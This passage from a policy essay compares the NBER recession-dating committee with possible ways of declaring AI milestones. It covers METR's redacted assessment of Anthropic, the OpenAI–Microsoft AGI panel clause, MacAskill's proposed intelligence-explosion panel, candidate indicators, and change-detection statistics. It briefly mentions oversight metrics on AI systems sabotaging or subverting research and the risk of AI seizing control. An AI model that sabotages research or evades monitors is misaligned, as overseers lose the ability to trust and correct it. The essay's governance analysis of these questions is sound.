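METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline its requests and redact anything not already public. Anthropic told METR that it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

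Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how the company sped up its research would help competitors do the same, and could make AI progress faster. But the company also had a strong interest in how the public understood the result. It had a reason to make progress look faster, because that could attract investors to its share offering, and a reason to make it look slower, because crossing the threshold would bring new obligations and probably more attention from governments. An outsider cannot tell whether either affected the redactions.

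Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". His confirmation is useful because he has seen the evidence, but he is not independent of the company.

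George W. Bush's advisers were able to reanalyze the NBER committee's evidence in 2004, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can reanalyze the redacted evidence. METR also cannot make its finding official, because under the scaling policy the threshold counts as met only when Anthropic determines that it has been.

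## The OpenAI and Microsoft panel that was to confirm AGI

Unlike Anthropic's policy, an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave outsiders a formal role. If OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks, an independent expert panel would check the declaration. The panel would have judged a level of ability rather than a change in the rate of improvement, but like a panel on acceleration, it would have had to decide from imperfect evidence whether a disputed change had happened. Six months later the companies changed their contract again, which left the panel with nothing to decide.

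### Changing definitions of AGI

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in return for a licence to sell technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once AGI arrived. The companies defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had published almost the same words in its charter, but the contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

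Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). The definition of AGI did little to limit OpenAI's discretion because it did not specify which kinds of work to count or how to compare a machine's performance with a person's.

The companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023. According to documents that The Information described the following year, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In early 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, as GeekWire reported from the Musk trial. The closeness of the two figures suggests that the test was meant to let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay it almost everything it was due.

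Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor substitute for it. A company could earn $100 billion from useful software that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn little because competitors sell something similar. The test also depended on what OpenAI's systems were able to earn, not on what they had earned, so the companies could still have disagreed about a forecast.

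OpenAI and Microsoft already disagreed about how close AGI was. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* summarises a press report that OpenAI's executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they could soon declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause.

The expert panel was part of a settlement between OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's plan to convert its business into a more conventional for-profit company. Microsoft had a strong bargaining position. Court documents reviewed by GeekWire show that the 2019 deal had given it an effective veto over such changes. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not complete the conversion by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*.

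### What the panel's finding would have changed

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms on 28 October. Under those terms, OpenAI could declare AGI, and the panel could then verify the declaration. Neither the panel nor Microsoft could start the process.

| Microsoft's right | Without verified AGI | After the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the end of 2030 | Ends |
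| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Continues | Ends, with payments spread over a longer period |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to sell programmers access to its models | Continues | Ends |
| Licence to use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032, including models built after AGI |

OpenAI's announcement says only that the exclusive rights last "until" AGI and doesn't mention the panel, so the third row is based on the assumption that verification would have settled the date.

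The last row shows how much Microsoft had gained. A declaration could have cut it off from future models under the old contract, but under the new one it would have kept them and lost only the research methods, a category that included models OpenAI built only for internal use. That loss could still have mattered a great deal, because METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a company without access to a partner's internal models might not see the fastest progress.

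Even without the panel's confirmation, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have ended the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said these limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The revenue share would have made a slow decision expensive for OpenAI. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and its revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion. It therefore owed Microsoft about a third of a billion dollars for each month before verification. If the panel had taken 7.3 months, the NBER committee's average lag for a peak, the wait would have cost OpenAI about $2.4 billion, unless the contract backdated the finding. The payments would have grown quickly with OpenAI's sales, and The Information reported that they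 could have reached $135 billion through 2030.

### No sign that the panel ever met

*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the companies announced the panel without disclosing its members or how they would choose them. They did not publish the criteria either. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that the companies with the most money at stake were still making the decision. Outsiders could not judge whether this complaint was fair, because the panel's independence depended on an appointment process that the companies kept private.

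On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but they still did not say what the definition was. The October deal had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so it is unclear what maximum the panel would have applied if the contract still used the profit test.

Neither company seems to have announced appointing anyone to the panel, and there appears to be no report of it meeting. The companies may have chosen members privately, but OpenAI did not formally declare AGI while the arrangement was in force, so a panel would have had nothing to verify.

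The arrangement lasted until 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The cap is reportedly $38 billion, which is $97 billion less than OpenAI might otherwise have paid (Reuters, 2026, citing The Information).

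The April announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or Microsoft's access to research methods. Willison and other observers inferred from the wording about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September, when he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

### How the panel differed from the NBER committee

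| | NBER committee | OpenAI–Microsoft panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who may raise the question | The committee itself | Only OpenAI |
| Public definition | Yes, though it is vague | None published for the panel |
| Data | Mostly public statistics | Not disclosed |
| Money that depends on the answer | Little directly, since the dates have no legal force | Billions of dollars a year |
| Past decisions | Twelve announced turning points since 1978 | None |

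The panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration, because OpenAI could no longer end the payments on its own word. OpenAI's control over the first step would have mattered most if it had built AGI and said nothing, because the panel could not have acted. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare early, but it might also have feared that a declaration would bring regulation or public alarm. The NBER committee, by contrast, does not need anyone's permission to consider whether a recession has begun.

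A published definition would have helped less than it might seem, because the panel had no earlier cases to show how it would apply one. The NBER committee's definition of a recession is vague, but readers can study how the committee applied it in 2001 or 2020. It would have been hard for the panel to build a useful record, since AGI could arrive only once and its only other decisions would have been to reject premature declarations by OpenAI.

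The panel might have had one advantage in data over METR's assessment of Anthropic. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential methods, so it could have challenged the evidence with far more knowledge than an ordinary outsider. But Microsoft also stood to gain from a delay in confirming AGI.

A more basic problem is that AGI may not be a distinct event. Romer and Romer defend recession dates on the grounds that recessions are distinct events. By March 2025, OpenAI no longer thought this was true of AGI. In a post quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that it used to expect a "discontinuous moment" but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, even an expert panel could not have found a true date. It could only have chosen a point in the series, and under the contract that choice would have transferred a large amount of money.

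### How money affects a declaration

The history of the clause supports the argument that when a declaration has large consequences, people have a reason to fight over it or bargain it away. OpenAI gained from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one, so each would have had reason to dispute every criterion and every proposed member of the panel. Nadella had already objected to two candidates for OpenAI's new board in November 2023 because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that OpenAI had asked for his opinion and could have ignored it, but few people would call a panel independent if one of the companies had screened its members in this way.

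The companies never had to dispute whether AGI had been reached, because they kept changing what depended on the answer. The $100 billion test dates from the year Microsoft invested $10 billion, the panel came with OpenAI's restructuring, and the revenue payments stopped depending on AGI when OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers. None of these changes followed from a discovery about how to recognise AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* describes AGI as a "bargaining chip", which fits this record.

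OpenAI and Microsoft probably had other motives in April 2026 besides avoiding a dispute. OpenAI was preparing to offer shares to the public, and investors would have found it hard to value a company that might owe Microsoft an extra $97 billion depending on what an unnamed panel decided. Both companies also gained freedom to work with others. But the uncertainty for investors still came from tying so much money to a vaguely defined event. The clause had survived for almost seven years, perhaps because AGI seemed distant for most of that time. As AGI came to seem closer, both companies had more to gain from agreeing on fixed terms.

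Four months after they did so, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had already reached AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, that remark might have been the first step towards ending the payments to Microsoft, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely have wanted to review it. Without the clause, he could say it at a product launch and let users judge for themselves. When a reporter asked if he was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

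This illustrates the opposite risk, that people may ignore a declaration if it has no consequences. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that nothing would change overnight. The remark made headlines, but nobody had to accept it, reject it or produce evidence.

A week later, an outside body, the AGI Society, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so a panel would have had to decide how to judge Astra's uneven results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench. The makers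 of ARC-AGI-3 warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. None of these scores directly measures whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The panel would also have had to decide which system it was judging. OpenAI announced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow within days of Brockman's remark, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it. The 2019 contract referred to "a" system, so the proof would not have counted in Astra's favour, though OpenAI could have declared AGI based on the internal model. With billions of dollars at stake, the contract would have forced someone to answer such questions, but nobody had to after April 2026.

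People take the NBER committee's declarations seriously even though no contract gives them force. Unlike Brockman, the committee's members have nothing to sell when they name a date, they give their reasons, and they have a long record. A new panel could adopt the first two features immediately, but it would have to build a record over time. If its decisions had large legal consequences, people might pay attention to it sooner, but companies would also have a reason to influence its membership before it had any reputation to protect.

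A panel whose finding would trigger a pause in AI development would face even more pressure of this kind, since a pause could cost every leading developer money. Writing the trigger into law would at least make it harder to bargain away. OpenAI and Microsoft could drop theirs in a single announcement because they were the only parties to the contract, even though AGI would affect many people besides their shareholders.

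## A proposed panel to declare an intelligence explosion, and the indicators it would need

In *Idea*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) suggests that a panel of experts should declare when an intelligence explosion has begun, and that the United States should then halt frontier AI development for a month and host an international convention. The note first appeared in January 2026, according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*. It is a rough sketch that he doesn't plan to develop further.

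Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the NBER committee for AI. MacAskill compares his convention to the founding of the United Nations, not to the dating of recessions. But his panel would be similar to the NBER committee in that its members would consult several indicators and then use their judgement.

### How the plan would work

MacAskill uses "intelligence explosion" broadly, for a period in which AI speeds up all technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. His plan has three steps:

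- Governments agree in advance on a threshold that marks the start of this period. Guidelines could include AI benchmarks, investment in AI and macroeconomic indicators, but a panel of leading experts decides whether AI has crossed the threshold.
- The United States commits in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month once the panel says so.
- During that month, delegates draft treaties on matters such as limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too, though the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

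Timing the threshold is the hardest part. MacAskill wants it to come late enough that politicians can see an explosion approaching and AI systems can help with the negotiations. He also wants it early enough that AI could not yet seize control and no country is so far ahead that it can ignore threats from the others.

The panel would therefore have to declare the start of an explosion before most of it had happened. The NBER committee declares the start of a recession after most of it has happened, so a panel that applied the committee's standard of certainty would probably miss the period in which MacAskill thinks a pause would be most useful.

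### Turning a gradual process into a step

MacAskill favours a declaration mainly because it would turn a gradual process into a sudden change. If AI progress speeds up a little every month, there is no particular day on which a government has to respond. A declaration would set one, which he thinks would make it easier for politicians to act and civil society to organise. Researchers and think tanks could also prepare for the convention years in advance.

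Evidence from recessions gives this argument some support. Eggers, Ellison and Lee found that consumer confidence fell when newspapers could announce a recession, even if GDP had barely passed the threshold for one. But in both 2008 and 2020 the American government acted before the committee announced a recession, so there is little sign that politicians need a declaration or respond to one.

The advance commitment would probably matter more than the declaration. Brockman's remark that OpenAI had reached AGI changed little, because payments no longer depended on it. But parties can withdraw a commitment, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. The United States could abandon MacAskill's pause even more easily, because it would not need another party's consent.

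The exact date would be partly arbitrary if progress were gradual. That would be a serious flaw in a historical record, but it matters less for a convention, which only has to meet at a useful time.

### Speed, rivals and incentives

MacAskill accepts that his plan works only if the explosion takes between a few months and a few years. If it took days or weeks, it could be nearly over before the delegates arrived. He thinks this is very unlikely, and suggests the pause could begin automatically if countries had agreed to it beforehand.

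A simple model gives a similar timescale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems did all AI research. Better software would add to the AI workforce, which would then improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. If *A* is the quality of the software, its growth rate is proportional to:

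*A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much progress extra research effort brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

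4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks, so a one-month pause would hold back most of a year's worth. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which could slow or stop the process.

MacAskill also concedes that a month-long pause may be too long if the leading country is only a few months ahead. Rivals could use the time to catch up or to steal the leader's models. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. If the American lead were the same size, a month-long pause by the US alone would use up a quarter of it. Rivals might be closer than that, since the estimate doesn't cover models they have not released. A joint pause would protect the lead, but countries would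 need a way to check that the others had stopped.

The leading country might also prefer to race ahead and keep the benefits for itself. MacAskill replies that pausing would make theft, supply disruptions and military attack less likely, and that political leaders would feel uneasy about an explosion. Some people at the leading companies have since called for restraint. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to The Decoder. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. These statements suggest that companies might accept a pause that also bound their competitors, but they don't show that the US government would commit to one.

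### An explosion declared too early, or never

A commenter on MacAskill's proposal thought that a panel might declare an explosion because AI had reached some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. MacAskill's design provides some protection by letting the experts overrule the benchmarks. The Sahm rule had no such check when it signalled a recession in 2024. But this check helps only if the experts can recognise an explosion, and they have no past cases to learn from. A false alarm would delay research by a month and also make governments less willing to pause again.

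The same reader worried that the explosion might never come. Governments could spend years waiting for it while neglecting the dangers of gradual progress. Leaders who thought an explosion impossible might also make generous promises they never expected to keep.

This could realistically happen. The three estimates behind the 17-month calculation are very uncertain, and the 90% ranges for two of them include values at which progress would slow rather than accelerate. One remedy would be to hold the convention by a fixed date even if the panel had declared nothing. This would fit MacAskill's plan, because he sees no significant downside to calling a convention if progress turns out to be slow.

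Choosing the experts would also be difficult. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might come. An exact threshold might not settle the dispute. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote a researcher who said that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the underlying risk. Chan, Winter and colleagues leave the precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

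### Leading, coincident and lagging measures

MacAskill does not say which benchmarks the panel should use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes the fullest list of candidates, with 14 metrics. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of them are lagging indicators, because they record automation that has already happened. But automation comes before any acceleration it causes, so these metrics can still move before the acceleration does. The table sorts ten of the metrics by when they would probably move relative to an acceleration, and adds the economic measures from a Stanford project.

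| Probable timing | Measure | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | AI performance on AI research tasks | Mostly public |
| Leading | Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Outsiders can run trials, but they are expensive |
| Leading | Use of AI in high-stakes research decisions | Companies |
| Leading | Actions that AI systems may take without human approval | Companies |
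| Leading | How researchers divide their time | Companies |
| Leading | How companies divide their computing power | Companies, with rough public estimates |
| Leading | Computing power as a share of research spending | Companies |
| Coincident | Staff estimates of their productivity gains | Companies |
| Coincident | Reduction in the computing power needed for a given test score | Companies, with some public estimates |
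| Lagging | Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Partly public |
| Lagging | Growth, productivity and other economic statistics | Public |

Headcount is a lagging indicator because companies may keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks that need people. The paper's other four metrics test whether people can still supervise AI research. They measure how often oversight systems catch deliberate sabotage, how models behave in tests of misalignment, how many defects get past reviewers, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. These metrics could help a panel decide how dangerous an acceleration was, but they would not help it date one.

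AI progress may not accelerate in step with the automation of research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI could do almost all research tasks while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace of progress. Progress might then jump when AI took over that task, even though the measured share of automated work had hardly changed. A panel that watched only the extent of automation could declare an acceleration years too early and then miss the real one.

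### What the economic statistics show

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* comes closer than any other project to the committee's method of reading several public data series together. It follows 12 indicators of explosive economic growth and updates them monthly. They include output, productivity, real interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. Three of the 12 come from a list that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2021.

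The tracker grades the evidence from each indicator by a fixed rule. A statistical model uses data up to 2019 to simulate the values expected if the underlying trend had stopped in 2010. An actual figure higher than at least 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one higher than at least 95% counts as strong evidence. A figure in the lowest fifth counts as evidence against takeoff.

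In mid-2026, two of the 12 indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Even if nothing had changed, two or three indicators would probably reach the mild grade or higher by chance. The two strong results also don't show that anything has sped up. The share of income going to capital and the share of software and research in business assets had already been rising for years, and the method counts a continued rise as evidence because it holds the expected trend flat after 2010.

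Output and productivity growth, which should eventually rise in an explosion, looked normal. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over earlier but more speculative signs, so the normal readings are good evidence that AI had not yet transformed the economy. They are much weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, which could double inside a few companies long before national output responded. Economists also have trouble isolating AI's effects. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, described much of the debate about AI and employment as "guesswork", according to Fortune (2026). MacAskill lists macroeconomic indicators among his possible guidelines, but they would probably move too late for his purpose.

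### Six indicators for an AI panel

The next table sketches a list of indicators modelled on the committee's six monthly series. It leaves out the economic statistics because they can turn too early or too late, as the unemployment rate can when the committee dates recessions. Where no regular series exists, the table gives how often a panel could reasonably request the data.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Main flaw |
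|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's public tests | With each major model | The best models can outgrow the longest tasks |
| Capability index | Epoch AI's public index | With each major model | The estimated speed-up depends on where the analyst places the break |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Companies' training records | Every six months | It does not show what caused the improvement |
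| Share of research work that AI leads | Companies' internal records | Monthly | Companies can define "leads" differently |
| Uplift | An outside survey of companies' researchers | Quarterly | People judge their own productivity poorly |
| Share of computing power that AI systems use for internal research | Companies' internal records | Monthly | It also changes with efficiency and customer demand |

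The two public indicators are the easiest to check, but neither is enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. However, METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic reports was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The speedup in the capability index depends heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. Forecasting AI Futures reports that Anthropic's version of the index sped up by a factor of 1.86 with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 with a break one model later.

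A panel that tracked how much AI research is automated would have to decide what counts as automated before it saw the figures. At Anthropic, the share of work that AI leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners should abandon assumptions of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic would be about halfway to that threshold if only work that AI leads counted. But Bodkin and colleagues report that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the company's research, so a looser definition would put Anthropic far past the threshold already.

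Uplift is hard to measure and interpret, and the evidence for it can be thin. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge the risk from Opus 4.6, because its models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. An outside survey could use a larger sample and repeat the same questions. In May, METR (2026) published one that asked people how much AI tools had increased the value of their work and, on one question, requested estimates for March of 2025, 2026 and 2027.

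Counting code would avoid self-reports but introduce other errors. METR (2026) explained in a July note that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. AI may also produce some low-stakes code over 20 times faster, though that code has only 5% to 20% of the usual value.

Even with an accurate uplift figure, the panel would not know the pace of progress. The METR note's guess was that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research was about five times, and Anthropic's statement implied a factor of roughly 40. The definitions of productivity differ somewhat, but the panel could not treat a reported tenfold uplift as proof that progress had doubled while informed people disagreed this much.

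Each of the six indicators could also be misleading. A fall in customer demand, for example, can raise the share of computing power left for internal research. Agreement among several indicators would be more convincing, especially if they came from different companies and kinds of data.

### Evidence from the companies under judgement

All six of the committee's monthly series are public, but only two of the six indicators in the table are. The payroll survey covers so many employers that no single one can do much to change the total, and none has much reason to care which month the committee chooses. An AI panel would depend on a handful of companies for data, and under MacAskill's plan a declaration would stop those companies' most valuable work for a month.

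Such a plan gives companies a reason to report less automation than they have. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that fear of government intervention could have this effect, and that outsiders would find the figures hard to verify. A company could keep its figure for AI-led research low without lying, by leaving a person formally in charge of work that AI did almost alone. Companies that wanted to impress investors would have the opposite incentive, so a panel could not correct every figure in the same direction.

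California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered some figures, including measures of staff productivity and of how AI agents contribute to research. OpenAI also reports how often its agents succeed at tasks and need human help. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has said at what level of these metrics it would limit its work.

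Companies have little reason to publish much more on their own. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem, since a company that publishes more than its rivals may help them or attract regulators. They suggest that companies agree on common measurements, possibly with the government's help, because outsiders who rely on indirect signs would be far worse at detecting an acceleration.

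Confidential reporting could partly remove the obstacle. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics privately and perhaps publish only industry totals, roughly as a statistical agency does with employers' answers. This would work less well for AI because there are only three or four leading companies, and each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn a lot about the others. Companies could also hire outside organisations to run surveys under a standard protocol, which would make the answers easier to compare and harder to manipulate.

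A panel would still need someone to check the records. METR's access to Anthropic shows that a company may allow this, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily. Chan, Winter and colleagues think policymakers should consider mandatory reporting and auditors who work inside AI companies, much as American regulators place inspectors in nuclear plants. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote the paper, so some senior people at the companies accept the case for stronger access. Until governments require access, any company could withdraw its data when a panel was about to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

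Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based on whether staff understand their own research, rather than on the pace of progress. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody could, the company would stop that work until someone did, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release models. Auditors could start before anyone agreed on how to define an intelligence explosion. But staff might still understand their work if the pace of progress doubled, so a panel would need the other indicators to detect an acceleration.

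## What waiting for certainty would cost

Even with good indicators, an AI panel would have to decide how much evidence to gather before announcing an acceleration. Statisticians have studied this kind of decision since the 1940s, often to detect when a factory machine has gone wrong. Their work gives a rough idea of how long a panel would need to detect a given acceleration, and how much time it could save by accepting more false alarms.

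### Trading delay against false alarms

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) proposed examining cases one at a time and stopping once the evidence was strong enough to choose. The investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each wrong choice to accept. Here, the evidence is the likelihood ratio from Hamilton's model of recessions, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Wald showed that when there is no real effect, the chance that such a ratio reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the investigator keeps looking.

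Wald's test suits a batch of goods that is either sound or faulty from the start. A machine that breaks down in the middle of the day is harder to catch, because a long run of good readings can bury the first bad ones. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total:

*W*(*n*) = max{0, *W*(*n* − 1) + ℓ(*n*)}

Here ℓ(*n*) is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the latest reading. Before the change, it is negative on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, it is positive on average, so the total climbs until it reaches a threshold and triggers an alarm.

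Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, looked for the best possible rule of this kind. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, he was the first to ask which rule has the shortest average delay in the worst case, given a minimum average time between false alarms. He showed that Page's rule comes close to the best when false alarms have to be rare. If α is the number of false alarms per reading and *D* is the average evidence each reading adds after the change, the shortest achievable delay is roughly:

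delay ≈ ln(1/α) / *D*

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed delay of about 2.3/*D* readings. If the change is small compared with the noise, *D* is small and the added delay is long.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which readings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. After the 500th reading, their average rises to 0.1, a change too small to see on a graph. Page's rule detected the change 60 readings later with a threshold of 2, but a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at the 112th reading.

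The delay of 60 readings was lucky. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 2 takes about 250 readings on average to detect a change this small, and it gives a false alarm about every 1,000 readings. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the average delay to about 90 readings, but it gives a false alarm about every 190.

Most of this research sets a limit on false alarms and then minimises the delay in detecting a change. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, also considers the reverse problem, setting a limit on the delay and then minimising false alarms. The NBER committee behaves as if it were solving the first problem, but an AI panel would be solving the reverse one if its warning had to arrive in time for governments to act.

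### Why an acceleration shows slowly at first

Output and employment fall in a recession, but in an AI acceleration the best scores, which were already rising, simply rise faster. The gap between the new trend and the old one starts at zero and widens a little each month, so the first few readings give almost no evidence of a change.

Suppose a capability index used to follow a straight line, and its slope then rises by *d* points a month. Let *x*(*i*) be the gap between the index and its old trend *i* months after the break. Each reading also contains a random error with standard deviation *s*. If nothing has changed, *x*(*i*) averages zero. If the slope has changed, it averages *d* × *i*. For errors that follow a bell curve, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for month *i* is:

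ℓ(*i*) = [2*d* × *i* × *x*(*i*) − *d*²*i*²] / 2*s*²

When the acceleration is real, this averages *d*²*i*² / 2*s*². The second month therefore brings four times as much evidence as the first, and the third brings nine times as much. The squares of the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to about *n*³/3, so the total evidence after *n* months is about:

*d*²*n*³ / 6*s*²

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, obtained the same kind of result for sensors that watch aircraft engines for gradual wear. For odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a change, starting from even odds, the total has to reach ln 100, or about 4.6. The wait is then:

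*n* ≈ (6 × 4.6 × *s*² / *d*²)^(1/3)

If an index used to rise by one point a month, with random errors of 3 points, and its pace doubles, *d* is 1 and the wait is about 6 months. If it speeds up by 30%, the lowest figure that would not have surprised METR in its assessment of Anthropic, *d* is 0.3 and the wait is about 14 months. The next table shows how the wait depends on the standard of proof. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real index.

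| Odds required | Months if the pace doubles (*d* = 1) | Months if it rises by half (*d* = 0.5) | Months if it rises by 30% (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| 100 to 1 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 16.1 |

A stricter standard of evidence would add little delay in detecting a change of slope. Raising the required odds from 10:1 to 1,000:1 would lengthen the wait by only 44%, because evidence accumulates quickly once the gap between the old and new trends is wide. The same change would triple the wait for a sudden jump to a new level. Halving the noise in the data would shorten the wait for a change of slope by 37%, more than the 31% reduction from relaxing the odds from 1,000:1 to 10:1.

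These waits are typical, but the actual wait depends heavily on chance. Six months after a doubling, the odds would be between about 7 to 1 and 4,000 to 1 in two cases out of three. A panel could be almost certain by then, or still have little evidence.

### Why the real wait would be longer

The calculation assumes that the panel knows the old trend exactly, knows which month it broke in, and gets an independent reading every month, none of which would be true in practice.

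The panel would have to estimate the old trend from past data. With one year of monthly readings and errors of 3 points, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.25 points a month, almost as large as the smaller change in the example. Two years of readings would reduce it to about 0.09, but only if the trend was stable throughout. Epoch AI's evidence that the ECI had already sped up in 2024 shows that a baseline can easily include an earlier acceleration.

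If the panel doesn't know when the trend broke, it has to test every possible starting month. Some of those tests will suggest a break by chance, so the panel needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms as rare as they would be if it knew the month.

The readings would not be independent either. A capability index moves when a developer releases a major model, and one unusually high or low score can affect it until the next release. If the panel got independent information only every third month, evidence would build up a third as fast. The waits of 6 and 14 months would grow to about 9 and 20 months.

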